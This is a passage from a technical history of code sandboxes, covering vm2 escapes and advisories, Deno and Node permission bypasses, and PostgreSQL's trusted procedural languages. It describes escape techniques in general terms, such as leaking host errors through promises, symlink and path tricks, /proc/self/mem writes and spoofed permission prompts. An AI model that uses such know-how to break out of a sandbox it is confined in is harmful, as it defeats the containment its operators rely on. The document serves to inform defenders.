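Exceptions are one way host objects can reach guest code. When a host function fails, the engine passes an error object to the nearest `catch` block, which may be the guest's. A raw host error gives the guest a path to the host's constructors, as any other host object does. In versions before 3.6.11, a guest could call itself until the stack overflowed in host code, which produced a host error. To catch such errors, vm2 rewrites the guest's source so that each `catch` block first passes the error to a cleaning function. In 2023, attackers found that they could cause a host exception inside the cleaning function. Version 3.9.17 fixed this flaw.

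Errors can also contain other errors, so the cleaning function has to search them:

- CVE-2026-26332 used `SuppressedError`, which holds two errors at once. Version 3.11.0 fixed it and extended the search to `AggregateError`, which holds a list of errors.
- The search still ignored `cause`, a property that records what led to an error. According to GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/Vm2 package*, vm2's own notes on attacks claimed that it covered this property.
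- After the developers added `cause`, version 3.11.6 still let a host object through if the search met the same `AggregateError` twice.

WebAssembly, a compact binary format that V8 runs alongside JavaScript, bypasses the rewriting because it has no JavaScript source. The exploit for CVE-2026-26956 combined WebAssembly with an error that occurs when a program tries to convert a symbol, a special kind of property key, to text. OSV's *CVE-2026-26956* describes a full escape from version 3.10.4 that needed no cooperation from the host, worked only on Node 25 and was fixed in version 3.10.5. Probably because of this flaw, vm2 now removes `WebAssembly.JSTag`, which would let WebAssembly code catch JavaScript exceptions.

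Guest code could also get host errors through promises. A promise represents a result that is not ready yet, and a program gives its `then` and `catch` methods callbacks for the engine to run later. vm2 gave guests its own version of `Promise` that cleaned what the callbacks received. But `async` functions always return the context's original kind of promise, and vm2 did not properly clean what that promise's callbacks received. A guest could therefore make an `async` function fail with a host error and receive that error in its callback (CVE-2026-22709).

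The guest can also influence how the engine creates promises. When a promise method creates a new promise, the engine chooses its class based on the old promise's constructor and a property called `Symbol.species`. A guest can specify its own class there, and the engine may then pass that class a raw host error. vm2 resets the property before such operations, but its developers missed one place and added the reset there in version 3.11.4.

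Other callbacks raise the same problem. The engine treats any object with a `then` method like a promise and calls that method itself. Before vm2 3.11.3, a guest could combine this behavior with an asynchronous generator, a function that produces a series of results over time, to receive an error that vm2 had not cleaned.

The last group consists of objects that the V8 engine or Node.js creates without an explicit request from host or guest code. To format an error's stack trace, V8 can call a function the guest has defined and pass it objects that describe each call. Before vm2 3.9.15, some of these were host objects when an asynchronous error went unhandled. Node's `inspect` function, which prints objects, also calls methods that those objects define, and several escapes used it.

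### Escapes and the decision to stop

vm2 already had a history of escapes by 2021, when a user who signed as Cris asked for a security policy and published advisories. The request listed eight earlier breakouts and said the list might be incomplete. Version 3.9.11 closed another escape in 2022.

Reports of vm2 escapes became more frequent in 2023. CSA Singapore's *Critical Vulnerabilities in vm2 Library* (2023), a government alert of 20 April, covered two flaws rated 9.8 out of 10 for severity. One affected versions up to 3.9.15 and the other affected versions up to 3.9.16, so users who installed the fix for the first were still exposed to the second. Version 3.9.18 then fixed an escape in which JavaScript's own rules for proxies caused the engine to create an unexpected host object.

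On 23 May, SeungHyun Lee of KAIST Hacking Lab reported problems that the maintainers could not solve. The maintainer XmiliaH wrote in vm2's *Discontinued* that fixing them would require "changing the whole sandboxing strategy". XmiliaH attributed most of the recent flaws to Node.js intercepting calls that native code should have handled, and nobody on the project had examined those cases before.

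Simek announced the end of the project in July 2023. He blamed the growing complexity of Node.js and described an escape "so complicated that fixing it seems impossible". The maintainers published the advisories, marked the package as deprecated and agreed with Lee to withhold the exploit for 28 days to give users time to switch to something else. Below Simek's announcement, the page still had immunity to all known methods of attack in its list of vm2's features, although the existence of ways around the sandbox was among the known issues further down.

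Some users looked for a way to keep using vm2. One asked whether rejecting guest code that contained certain words would help, and was told that the code could make the same calls in many other ways. Another was already running vm2 inside a separate, restricted process, which limited what escaped code could reach.

### The revival and the advisories of 2026

Simek revived vm2 in October 2025 with version 3.10.0. According to CNews' *В библиотеке vm2 снова нашли лазейку для выхода из «песочницы»* (2026), that version fixed every vulnerability known at the time. A month later, Snyk's *vm2* listed no known security issues and gave the package a health score of 94 out of 100. The library had remained popular throughout, and Snyk later counted about 1.5 million downloads a week.

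CVE-2026-22709, the flaw in promise callbacks, followed in January 2026. The Hacker News' *Critical vm2 Node.js Flaw Allows Sandbox Escape and Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) says version 3.10.2 fixed it, and CNews reports that 3.10.1 had fixed part of the problem before 3.10.2 strengthened the repair. But according to NVD's *CVE-2026-44001*, 3.10.2 cleaned only the callbacks for failed promises. A guest could still crash the host process with a promise whose failure no code handled.

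The Hacker News' *vm2 Node.js Library Vulnerabilities Enable Sandbox Escape and Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) listed another twelve critical flaws in May. One of them, CVE-2026-24120, bypassed the fix for a 2023 flaw involving promises.

vm2's *Changelog* records 28 advisories closed in five successive releases.

| Release | Advisories closed | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|
| 3.11.0 | 13 | Arrays, promises, nested errors, changes to host prototypes, module loading |
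| 3.11.1 | 1 | A sandbox created inside another sandbox |
| 3.11.2 | 3 | Faults in or left by the repairs in 3.11.0 |
| 3.11.3 | 1 | Asynchronous generators |
| 3.11.4 | 10 | Host prototypes, symbols, WebAssembly, module lists |

Researchers continued to find flaws after these releases. GitLab's list has 45 entries for 2026, and the full number is probably higher because the list omits at least CVE-2026-26956. Some of the flaws fall short of a full escape but let a guest crash the host, exceed its memory limit or read information about other requests. Many work only if the host has allowed a particular module. The count also depends on how hard people looked, so it doesn't show that vm2 was weaker in 2026 than in 2022.

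### Repairs that opened new holes

CVE-2026-24118 shows how hard the bridge was to repair. Array methods use `constructor` and `Symbol.species` to decide what kind of object to return, and a guest could set these on a host array to get past the membrane. GitLab lists every version before 3.11.0 as affected. In 3.11.0, vm2 began to neutralise the two properties before each call to the host and restore them afterwards.

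To restore the properties, vm2 saved their old values in an ordinary array on the guest's side. JavaScript lets a program define a setter, a function that runs when something assigns to a given property. A guest could define one for the positions in every array. When vm2 added a record to its array, the engine ran the guest's setter and passed it the record, which gave the guest access to a host object. This vulnerability is CVE-2026-44008.

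Like rexec's table of built-ins, the repair was vulnerable to tampering because it relied on something the guest could change. Version 3.11.2 fixed the flaw, and the developers adopted a rule that the bridge's own containers must never run guest code. Two releases later, they corrected the same mistake in the code that formats stack traces, although it had not exposed any host object there.

The other two advisories in 3.11.2 also stemmed from 3.11.0. That release had changed how the cleaning function wrapped errors, partly for consistency, which made vm2 treat some of the guest's own objects as host objects. A guest could exploit this to obtain a real host function. Version 3.11.0 had also added a check to stop guests from naming an internal variable that held vm2's security functions. The check examined the source text, so a guest could still reach the variable by building its name at runtime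 and looking it up on the global object.

Changes in Node.js and V8 opened further holes in vm2. Node 26 enabled a feature that lets WebAssembly wait for promises, and the promises it returned inherited directly from the host's `Promise`, with no proxy in between. vm2 removed the two functions responsible in version 3.11.4. Researchers then reported an escape on Node 26 through a different WebAssembly function, and another that depended on a V8 optimisation. V8 tracks whether a program has replaced the standard promise methods and skips some work if it hasn't. On Node 26, it did not detect that vm2 had replaced them. Van Rossum's remark that every change is a potential security hole applies here to V8, which vm2's maintainers did not control.

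### Modules and options

Many of the remaining advisories concern NodeVM, the version of vm2's sandbox that lets guests load modules. The host chooses which ones, and the bridge wraps them as read-only, but this doesn't limit what their functions can do. According to GitLab's list, a guest allowed to use `tls`, the module for encrypted connections, could replace the certificate authorities that the whole host process trusted. With `crypto`, it could load a native library into the process. In both cases, the guest only called a function the host had given it, and the function worked as Node's developers had designed it.

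A host can also allow every built-in module with a wildcard and exclude the dangerous ones, and vm2 keeps its own list of modules it always refuses. Like rexec's list of forbidden functions, these exclusions were incomplete. The vm2 project disclosed in May 2026 that its list omitted `process`, which can load any other module, and `inspector/promises`, a second form of a debugging module that vm2 already refused. When a host excluded the network modules, guests could still use Node's undocumented versions of them, whose names begin with an underscore.

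Before version 3.12.1, the list also omitted `child_process`, the module that starts other programs. GitLab lists this as a vulnerability. However, vm2's documentation had previously described access to `child_process` through the wildcard as intentional and told hosts not to use the wildcard for untrusted code.

The `nesting` option lets guest code create another vm2 sandbox inside its own. In May 2026, Sinha reported in *vm2* that the guest could choose the inner sandbox's settings and so run any command, even if the host had forbidden the outer sandbox to load modules. Version 3.11.1 would not start a sandbox with `nesting` on and `require`, the option that controls module loading, set to `false`. A host that left out `require` still passed this check, because a missing option is not exactly equal to `false`. Version 3.11.4 accepted only a settings object for `require`, but an empty list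 also passed because JavaScript treats lists as objects. vm2's maintainers describe nesting as an "escape hatch" and advise against enabling it for untrusted code, so these fixes only keep hosts from accidentally creating a sandbox that guest code can escape.

Copying an example from the manual could have the same effect. GitLab's *Critical remote code execution in vm2, a widely used Node.js sandbox library* describes an escape, which the company's researchers found with their own AI tools, that used one of the first examples in vm2's documentation. The example lets guests load external modules from the project's folder. That folder normally contains the installed packages, including vm2 itself, so the setting restricts guests less than it appears to. By default, vm2 loads external modules in the host's context, so guest code could load vm2 with the host's full authority.

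GitLab gave the flaw the maximum severity score of 10. Version 3.11.7 blocked the attack, but hosts that allow too broad a folder are still at risk. Snyk's *Remote Code Execution (RCE) Affecting vm2 package, versions &lt;3.11.7* (2026) gives 24 August as the disclosure date for what seems to be the same flaw or a closely related one.

### What vm2 advises now, and isolated-vm

vm2's documentation no longer claims immunity. Its maintainers expect that people will find new bypasses and tell users to install updates promptly and not to make vm2 their only defence. They consider it suitable for code from relatively trusted authors, such as plugins that somebody has reviewed, if the host needs fast, direct access to shared objects and adds other layers of protection. For code from complete strangers, they strongly recommend something else.

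Hosts also have to limit how much time and memory guest code uses. vm2's time limit covers only code that runs before the call to the sandbox returns, and NodeVM has no effective time limit. The memory cap added in 3.11.0 is off by default and covers only individual requests for one kind of memory, so the documentation recommends limiting the whole process as well.

vm2's list of alternatives includes isolated-vm, the one Simek recommended in 2023. It runs the guest in a separate V8 isolate, an instance of the engine with its own heap. A JavaScript object in one heap cannot hold an ordinary reference to an object in another, so a guest has no chain of `constructor` properties to follow into the host. The host has to copy data across or provide access through special handles. This separation removes most of the escape routes that vm2 tries to block one by one, but also the direct sharing that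 attracted people to vm2. When a user asked in 2023 for a vm2-compatible wrapper around isolated-vm, another replied that it would not be easy to make one fully compatible.

vm2's documentation groups isolated-vm with alternatives that offer "true process or hardware-level isolation", which overstates the case. Separate isolates still share one operating-system process, so a guest that exploits a memory error in V8 can attack the host's memory. The same documentation lists isolated-vm as being in maintenance mode and requiring manual updates of V8, a drawback when engine flaws are the main remaining danger. The Hacker News quotes the security company Semgrep as noting that vm2's maintainers recommend Docker containers even so.

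isolated-vm has had a serious vulnerability of its own. During the 2023 discussion, a user pointed out a flaw that let attackers run code, and Lee explained that it applied only if the host accepted cached V8 data from an untrusted source. V8 uses this data to avoid compiling a script again, so the attack resembles Rigo's forged compiled file in Python.

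## Granting permissions to a whole program: Deno's flags

Node's vm module and vm2 ran the guest beside host code that could already use files and the network, so the guest only had to reach one of the host's objects to escape. Deno treats the whole program as the guest. The user chooses the program's permissions with command-line flags when starting it, and Deno checks them outside the JavaScript code.

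*Secure by Default* (Theobald, 2026) describes Deno as a second attempt by Ryan Dahl, who had co-founded Node.js and seen it repeatedly criticised for security problems. Node.js gives every package full access by default. According to Deno's *Security and permissions*, a Deno program starts without access to files, the network, environment variables (settings a process receives at startup, often including passwords) or other programs.

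### The layer between JavaScript and the operating system

Neither JavaScript nor V8, the engine that Deno shares with Node.js, has a function for opening a file, so the runtime around the engine has to supply one. In Deno, that function passes the request to a layer written in Rust, a memory-safe language, and that layer calls the operating system. Deno checks permissions in this layer, which AlHamdan and Staicu (2025), in *Welcome to Jurassic Park*, describe as a wrapper around the engine that is supposed to intercept all input and output.

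Most of the tricks that defeated rexec and vm2 give a guest no extra permissions in Deno. A guest can follow `constructor` to the function that turns text into code, but the resulting code has the same permissions as the rest of the program. Deno's documentation explicitly allows a program to run any code this way, wherever the code came from.

Deno has eight kinds of permission: reading files, writing files, using the network, reading or setting environment variables, reading system information, starting other programs, loading native libraries and importing code from the web. Each has an allow flag and a deny flag, and the user can limit most of them to particular files, hosts or names.

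### One request to read a file

Suppose a user starts a program from a terminal with this command:

```
deno run --allow-read=./data --deny-read=./data/keys report.ts
```

`Deno.readTextFile` passes the requested path to the Rust layer, which compares it with the two rules before opening anything.

| Requested file | Rules that match | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `./data/prices.csv` | Allow | Deno opens the file |
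| `./data/keys/api.txt` | Allow and deny | Deno refuses, because deny takes precedence |
| `./notes.txt` | Neither | Deno pauses the program and asks the user |

In the last case, the prompt names the file and offers three answers: yes, no, or yes to all reads. Once the user has agreed, later requests for the same access go ahead without a prompt. If the program isn't connected to a terminal, or the user has passed `--no-prompt`, Deno refuses without asking. A refused request raises an error, which the program can handle like any other. The operating system still applies its own rules to requests that Deno approves, so a program can't open a file that its user couldn't.

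A program can also give up a permission it no longer needs, for example after reading its configuration file at startup. Companies that want one policy for many programs can have Deno send each permission check to a separate process, called a permission broker. Deno then ignores its own permission flags and shuts down if it loses contact with the broker. But if one of Deno's functions lacks a permission check, the broker never receives the request and can't deny it.

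### Every package gets the same permissions

All code on a thread has the same permissions, whoever wrote it. AlHamdan and Staicu illustrate this with a program that uses `earthstar`, a package for distributed storage. The program's author can see the line that reads an image file, but the network request is hidden inside the package's `sync` method. To load `earthstar`, Deno makes 114 requests to four domains to fetch its dependencies. If the user grants network access so that `sync` works, all of those dependencies can use the network too.

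Java's SecurityManager could give each body of code its own permissions. Deno uses a much simpler rule, giving all code on the same thread the same permissions. It doesn't need to inspect the call stack, and a library never has to raise its privileges for a caller. But a malicious package can use every permission that the rest of the program needs. A developer can restrict the package by running it in a Web Worker, a separate thread that can have fewer permissions.

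Users also tend to grant more than a program needs. AlHamdan and Staicu studied 5,400 packages from deno.land, then Deno's main registry. They found that developers often recommended permission for a whole category, such as all network access, and documented the required permissions poorly. They blamed the command line, where a precise policy could take tens or even hundreds of arguments. Deno now lets a project keep its permissions in a configuration file, which should help, but many Java developers granted everything even though Java's policy had always been in a file.

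### Sending data out through an import

Deno loads a program's modules before running them. It did not check permissions for static imports (those it could find by reading the source), even if it had to download the module from a stranger's server. AlHamdan and Staicu used this exemption to send data over the network from a program that had permission only to read and write files. Their program read the system's list of users, then added an import to its own source file, with a web address that pointed to the attacker's server and contained the stolen text. The next time the user ran the program, Deno requested that address, which sent the text to the attacker.

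An attacker could also learn when somebody ran a program by including an import with a unique address, since the import needed no permission. Deno's developers had described this exemption as intentional. AlHamdan and Staicu report that the developers were reluctant at first but then agreed to limit where imports could come from. OSV's *GHSA-jv4x-jv3h-qff5* (2025) lists the `--allow-import` flag as the fix.

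By default, Deno now lets programs import code from seven hosts and from any npm package. It allows these hosts on the assumption that attackers can't steal data by putting it in the URLs a program requests from them. Two of the hosts serve files that anyone can publish on GitHub, so the protection depends on attackers being unable to see which URLs are requested, not on who wrote the code.

The exemption had also caused an earlier problem. Deno was supposed to check modules that a program chose while running, but GitLab's *Advisories for Cargo/Deno package* describes a 2021 flaw that let those modules import others unchecked. In Deno 1.7, the flaw affected every program that imported untrusted code.

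### Permission to run other programs

A program that Deno starts is an ordinary process with the user's full authority. Deno's permissions do not apply to it because its requests go straight to the operating system. A guest with permission to run `deno` can therefore start a second copy with every permission and use it to run code that the guest could not run itself.

The user can allow only certain programs, such as `git`, but the guest may still be able to substitute its own. If it can write to the folder that contains `git`, it can overwrite the program and then run the replacement. AlHamdan and Staicu note that it can also place a malicious program with the same name in a folder that the system searches first. Deno does block a related attack, which uses environment variables to make the operating system load extra libraries into a new process. A guest may set these variables only if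 it has permission to run all programs.

Native libraries cause the same problem within Deno's own process, because their machine code can call the operating system directly and bypass the Rust layer. Deno's documentation advises users to treat permission to run programs or load native libraries as equivalent to `--allow-all`, which turns off the sandbox.

Abbadini, Facchinetti and colleagues found the same gap in Node.js and in Bun, another JavaScript runtime. They proposed NatiSand, a component that uses Linux kernel security features to restrict these programs and libraries, because the JavaScript runtime cannot monitor what they do.

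A program that isn't malicious can also be a risk if it has permission to run other programs and handles hostile input. Deno includes a copy of Node's functions for starting programs, which can pass a command through a shell, the program that interprets typed commands. According to NixOS's *Nixpkgs security tracker*, Deno 2.7.0 and 2.7.1 put some arguments in the wrong kind of quotation marks, so the shell ran any commands hidden in them. An attacker therefore only needed to control an argument, such as a file name. Ecosyste.ms' *Security Advisories for Deno in cargo* lists four advisories for command injection, and the title of one describes an earlier fix as incomplete.

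### How guest code got past the checks

Deno's developers publish advisories for ways around a permission. These fall into six groups.

| Group | Example | What guest code could do | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic links and path forms | CVE-2026-49401, June 2026 | Read a denied file on a Mac by spelling its name differently | 2.7.14 |
| Network addresses | CVE-2026-49411, June 2026 | Connect to a denied address by writing it differently | 2.8.0 |
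| Special system files | CVE-2024-34346, 2024 | Gain other permissions by reading or writing files | 1.43 |
| Precedence of flags | CVE-2025-48888, June 2025 | Read files although the user had also denied all reads | 2.1.13, 2.2.13, 2.3.2 |
| Misleading prompts | CVE-2023-28446, March 2023 | Change the question that the user was answering | 1.31.2 |
| Functions without a check | CVE-2025-61786, October 2025 | Get information about a file it was not allowed to read | 2.2.15, 2.5.3 |

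### Paths and addresses with more than one meaning

Deno checks permissions against the text of a path, but the operating system determines which file that path refers to. NVD's *CVE-2021-41641 Detail* describes an early case, in versions up to 1.14.0, where a guest with write access to one directory could create a symbolic link there and use it to reach any other directory. Creating a link now requires unrestricted read and write permissions.

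Existing links are still a risk, because Deno checks the location of the link and not the location it points to. AlHamdan and Staicu describe a code repository with a `cache` folder that contains a link to the top of the file system. If a user downloads the repository, link included, and lets the program read and write only `cache`, the program can reach any file that the user can. Deno's documentation presents this as the way links work, with exceptions for certain system files. Anyone who grants access to a folder therefore has to know what links it contains.

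The June 2026 flaw arose because Deno compared file names byte by byte, whereas a Mac normally ignores capitalization and treats different encodings of an accented letter as the same. If the user had denied access to `passwörter.txt`, the guest could ask for the file with its name in capitals, and Deno would find no matching deny rule. GitLab's *CVE-2026-49401* (2026) rates the flaw as medium severity. CIRCL's *Deno* (2026) recommends listing what a program may access instead of what it may not. Deno then refuses a request with an unexpected spelling because it matches no allow rule.

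An allow rule has no effect if Deno doesn't check it. Debian's *CVE-2026-49406* describes a flaw involving packages that name a main file for Deno to load. A malicious package could use `..` in the path, as in rexec's `/tmp` example, to name a file outside its own folder, and Deno would read it without checking `--allow-read`. Version 2.7.12 fixed this.

Network addresses are ambiguous in a similar way. A user might deny access to 127.0.0.1, the address a computer uses for itself, to protect other services on the machine. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-49411* (2026), a guest could write this address as a single large number, which passed the check in Deno's copies of Node's network functions. Enginsight's *CVE-2026-49859* describes a related flaw in `fetch`, the standard function for web requests. Deno checked the host name against the deny rules but not the address the name pointed to,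 so an attacker could register a name that pointed to the denied machine. The Princeton researchers had used false answers from a name server against Java applets in 1996.

### Files that grant other permissions

On Linux, some file paths expose the kernel's information about a process rather than stored data. NVD's *CVE-2024-34346 Detail* gives two examples. A guest with permission to read all files could read the process's environment variables from `/proc/self/environ`. A guest with permission to write all files could change its own process's memory through `/proc/self/mem`. This could give it every permission, because that memory holds Deno's checks and the record of what the user has allowed. The reference monitor was therefore not tamper-proof against a guest with broad access to files.

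Deno repaired this in version 1.43 by requiring `--allow-all` for a program to read or write in `/proc`, `/sys`, `/dev` and `/etc`, according to *Deno permission escalation vulnerability via open of privileged files with missing `--deny`*. This is an entry in the security database of the programming language Julia, which distributes a copy of Deno. Deno seems to have relaxed the rule for `/etc` since then, because its current documentation includes an example that grants read access to `/etc` with the ordinary flag.

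A list of special paths cannot solve the whole problem. AlHamdan and Staicu use "shadow permissions" for permissions that a user grants unknowingly, and one of their examples needs only an ordinary file. A guest that can write anywhere can add commands to `.bashrc`, a script that runs outside Deno when the user opens a shell. The researchers argue that unrestricted write permission usually amounts to a complete bypass, but Deno's documentation gives that warning only about running programs and loading native libraries.

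### Contradictory flags and misleading prompts

When a user passed both `--allow-read` and `--deny-read` without naming any files, Deno mistakenly gave the allow flag precedence and permitted all reads. The other permissions had the same fault. In *Deno run with --allow-read and --deny-read flags results in allowed*, Julia calls this combination "nonsensical" and expects no real effect on users. That is probably right for commands people type themselves, but a script that assembles flags from several settings could combine the two by accident.

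Prompts have a different weakness, since the guest can influence the text the user reads. When a guest asked to run another program, Deno included the program's name in the prompt. GitLab's *CVE-2023-28446* (2023) explains that the name could contain terminal control codes, which erase and replace text on the screen. A guest could therefore disguise the prompt as a harmless question, and a user who answered yes would let it run any program it chose.

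Deno began removing control codes from the text shown in the prompt, but it still granted permission for the original text. According to Julia's *Deno's `deno_runtime` vulnerable to interactive permission prompt spoofing via improper ANSI stripping*, a guest could use a malformed code to make part of the path disappear from the prompt. The user saw a request for a file in `/tmp`, but Deno gave access to a system file. Safelite, the Python sandbox, had failed similarly when it checked one version of a string and used another.

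A third prompt flaw depended on timing. While one thread waited for the user's answer, another could clear the screen and write a different question. These attacks need a person at a terminal, so they don't work on a server that shows no prompts, but there the user has to decide on all permissions in advance.

### Functions without a check

Deno needs a permission check in every function that can reach a protected resource, as Java did, and its developers have missed several. In 2023, they found that programs could make web requests through Deno's copies of Node's `http` and `https` modules without network permission. Intruder reports that in versions 2.2.0 to 2.2.4, a guest could bypass the file checks with a database command that attaches a second database.

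The October 2025 case exposed less. According to Lutra Security's *CVE-2025-61786* (2025), a guest that had opened a file only for writing could get the file's details, such as its size, even if the user had denied read access. In 2026, Deno's developers fixed another function copied from Node.js, this one for loading environment variables from a file. It had let a guest with only read permission change the program's environment variables, according to Vulners' *CVE-2026-49983*.

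Many of these functions exist so that Deno can run packages written for Node.js, and each one is another place where the developers can forget a permission check. GitLab has ten entries for Deno in 2026. Five concern functions copied from Node.js, and a sixth concerns Node-style package folders. Two of the five, a faulty test for prime numbers and an encryption error, are unrelated to permissions.

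Memory errors could also defeat the checks, because Deno and the guest share a process. AlHamdan and Staicu consider such errors unlikely in Deno's Rust code and the remaining risk from V8 rather small. But GitLab lists a flaw in Deno 1.32.0 that let a guest shrink a block of memory while native code was using it. The native code could then read or write outside the block. Deno's developers thought it unlikely that anyone had exploited the flaw.

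### What Deno now recommends for untrusted code

Deno's permission system has had many bypasses, but its developers have kept repairing it rather than withdrawing it, and Deno still promotes it as protection against malicious npm packages. Most of the flaws above let guest code exceed a permission the user had granted or get around a deny rule. A few were worse. The web-request flaw of 2023 worked without network permission, and GitLab describes a flaw in versions 1.18.0 to 1.20.2 that let guest code bypass the checks and run shell commands.

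The company's advice has become more cautious. AlHamdan and Staicu quote an earlier promise that users would no longer need to audit their dependencies. Deno now includes a command that checks dependencies for known vulnerabilities, and its security documentation warns that "untrusted code is still scary". It recommends four measures and advises using all of them:

- Give the program only the permissions it needs, and prevent it from loading more code.
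- Run the untrusted part in a Web Worker with fewer permissions.
- Restrict the process with the operating system's own sandboxing features.
- Run everything in a virtual machine or a similar environment.

Deno also sells the last of these as a service, Deno Sandbox, which runs code in small Linux virtual machines in the company's cloud. Briefly's *Deno Sandbox launched for running AI-generated code* reports that Deno launched the service in beta on 3 February. Deno says it is designed for untrusted code and that each machine starts in under a second.

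Deno says its customers were building products that run code written by large language models immediately, without review. Such code often needs network access and an API key, which works like a password for another online service. Isolating the code from the machine's files would not stop it from sending the key to a stranger, so Deno Sandbox also controls which hosts the code can contact and protects the keys. The permission flags can limit hosts too, but a program that can read a key can send it to any allowed host.

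### Node's optional permission model

Node's permission model works similarly but is off unless the user passes `--permission`. The user can then allow a program to read or write particular files, and separate flags cover child processes, worker threads, native add-ons and, in recent versions, network access. A running program can check its permissions and, in Node 26, also drop them.

The restrictions do not always apply to the new threads and processes a program starts. Debian's *permissions.md*, a copy of the Node 22 documentation, warns that neither child Node processes nor worker threads inherit them. The Node 24 documentation mentions only worker threads. A recent flag lets a program load encryption keys through OpenSSL, the library Node.js uses for encryption. Node.js warns that the components that load the keys may access files or the network regardless of the program's other permissions.

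The larger difference is that Deno offers its permissions as a defence against malicious packages, whereas Node.js trusts every package and offers its permission model only as a safeguard against accidents. NodeSource's *Blocking Install Scripts Is Not a Silver Bullet* points out that even if npm stops a compromised package from running code during installation, the package's code can still run when the application imports it, and Node.js will be behaving as documented.

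Flaws in Node's permission model still receive CVE numbers, and they resemble the flaws in Deno's. Mondoo's *CVE-2025-55130* describes how a program with access only to its current directory could combine directories and symbolic links to read and write files elsewhere. The flaw affected four major versions of Node.js. Mondoo's *CVE-2026-21715* describes a path-resolving function that lacked a check comparable functions had, so a program could find out which files existed outside its permitted directories but could not read them.

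## PostgreSQL, a database that relied on several of these sandboxes

Deno's flags and Node's permission model restrict a whole program or thread, so they don't suit a database such as PostgreSQL, which runs users' functions inside a server process that itself needs access to files and the network. Users can write these functions in languages including Python, Perl, Java and Tcl, and PostgreSQL relied on a sandbox in each of those four to protect the server from users' code.

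According to PostgreSQL's *Function Security*, functions run with the operating-system permissions of the database server. PostgreSQL has its own rules about which user may read which table, but it stores all the tables in files that the server must be able to open. A function that can open files can therefore bypass those rules and read any table directly. A function with unchecked access to memory can also bypass them by changing the server's internal data.

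An operating-system sandbox around the server can't prevent this, because the server itself has to open the same files.

### Trusted and untrusted languages

PostgreSQL labels each language as trusted or untrusted. Ordinary users may create functions in a trusted language if an administrator has given them permission to use it. Only superusers, who are exempt from the database's access rules, may create functions in an untrusted one. Many languages come in both forms, and the untrusted form's name ends in "u", as in `plperl` and `plperlu`.

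The label limits who can write a function but not who can run it. For example, a superuser can write an email-sending function in an untrusted language and let everyone call it. The superuser must then ensure that callers cannot misuse it, just as whoever writes a function shared with one of Perl's compartments must.

In PostgreSQL, a "trusted" language is one that is trusted because it is tightly restricted. The term is easy to misread. The documentation for PL/Java, the extension for Java functions, notes that it could also suggest a language with few restrictions because it is trusted, like "a teenager with the car keys". When Hallgren (2005), in *Interpretation of TRUSTED*, asked PostgreSQL's developers what the label required, one reply gave the opposite meaning.

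Hallgren also asked whether a trusted language could allow file access when a superuser ran the function. Tom Lane, one of PostgreSQL's leading developers, compared this to a Unix administrator running other users' scripts. An ordinary user could write a harmless-looking function and wait for a superuser to call it, so a trusted language's restrictions must apply to every caller, including superusers.

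### PL/Python after rexec

PL/Python, the extension for writing functions in Python, was a trusted language because it ran those functions under rexec. In May 2003, Reifschneider warned PostgreSQL's developers in *Expect problems with PL/Python and Python version 2.2.3+ & 2.3+* that upcoming Python releases would disable rexec. He suggested they might simply remove rexec from PL/Python, which would let its functions do anything the server's account could do.

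Lane replied that PL/Python would then have to become untrusted, which would make it much less useful because few database administrators "of average paranoia levels" would want to make their users superusers.

Van Rossum replied that such administrators shouldn't trust rexec either, at least from Python 2.2 onwards. Fixing it would mean rethinking the security of the whole class merger, and nobody had volunteered. He would rather admit that Python had no secure restricted mode than "pretend everything is cool". He also mentioned going back to Python 2.1.3 as an option, although he had written in January that older versions had known holes too.

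Lane accepted this and concluded that PostgreSQL had to make the language untrusted or remove it. One user asked the developers to keep PL/Python because his group had been waiting for an untrusted version that could read files. The language became `plpythonu`, and its Python 3 version, `plpython3u`, is also available only as untrusted.

### One mask for the whole Perl interpreter

The same thing almost happened to PL/Perl, which relied on Safe. In early 2010, Bunce was still trying to keep Safe. His patch in *plperl _init settings* (Bunce, 2010) required Safe 2.25 and gave each compartment's package a random name. It also weakened the manual's promise that functions could not reach the server's internals, adding the qualifier "To the extent it is prevented by the Perl Safe module".

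PostgreSQL's developers soon abandoned Safe. PostgreSQL's *CVE-2010-1169* describes a flaw that let any authenticated user run arbitrary Perl code on the server if PL/Perl was enabled. On 13 May, Dunstan (2010) called Safe "fundamentally insecure" in *pgsql*, PostgreSQL's log of code changes, and announced the replacement he and Bunce had written.

The new design still used Perl's operator mask but applied it to an entire interpreter. Dunstan considered this much harder to subvert because there was "no container to be broken out of". Safe had to lift its mask after each run because the host was a Perl program in the same interpreter. PL/Perl's host is the database server, which is written in C, so the mask can stay on permanently. A guest's `DESTROY` method that runs late still cannot compile a forbidden operator.

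Crunchy Data's *Trusted and Untrusted PL/Perl*, a copy of the PostgreSQL manual, explains that each database role has its own interpreter for trusted functions and that untrusted functions run in a separate one. This keeps one user's functions from interfering with another's, if the installed Perl supports several interpreters in one process. If a user tries to create a trusted function that opens a file, PostgreSQL finds the forbidden operator when it compiles the function and refuses to create it.

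The change also made PL/Perl easier to use. Functions compiled much faster, and Perl's strict mode and sorting variables worked normally.

But the new design still includes some code that the mask never checks. PL/Perl loads a few helper modules before it applies the mask, so they may contain forbidden operators. A comment in the source code, in a copy hosted by Apache, warns that developers must trust these modules not to let guest code abuse such operators, which is "much harder than it sounds", and tells them not to add a module if they have any doubt about it or anything it loads. Guest code may still escape through one of these modules, though far less is exposed to it than when it shared an interpreter with an ordinary Perl program.

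### PL/Tcl's table of modules

PL/Tcl uses Safe Tcl, a restricted form of the Tcl language. According to PostgreSQL's *Overview*, functions get Safe Tcl's limited set of commands and a few more for querying the database and reporting messages. The untrusted version, PL/TclU, uses a full Tcl interpreter.

PostgreSQL fixed a hole in PL/Tcl on 17 May 2010, the same day it fixed the one in PL/Perl. Openwall (2010) reports that Lane discovered the hole and that it let users bypass the restrictions and run arbitrary Tcl scripts. According to NVD's *CVE-2010-1170*, PL/Tcl loaded code from a database table called `pltcl_modules` without checking who owned the table, so a user with the right to create a database could create the table and put a script in it.

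The flaw was in PL/Tcl's own loader, which loaded code from a place where a guest could write, not in Safe Tcl's list of commands. PL/Tcl has remained a trusted language.

### What a trusted language must not do

A few days later, David Fetter asked in *Specification for Trusted PLs?* where PostgreSQL specified what a trusted language must forbid. The manual had only a general statement that such a language was safe and would not let ordinary users bypass access restrictions.

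Under Lane's proposed rules, a trusted language would give its functions no access to system calls, including those for files and the network, or to the process's memory beyond the language's own variables. Functions would query the database only through the server's official interface, so that the usual permission checks apply, and would not be able to call the server's internal C functions directly.

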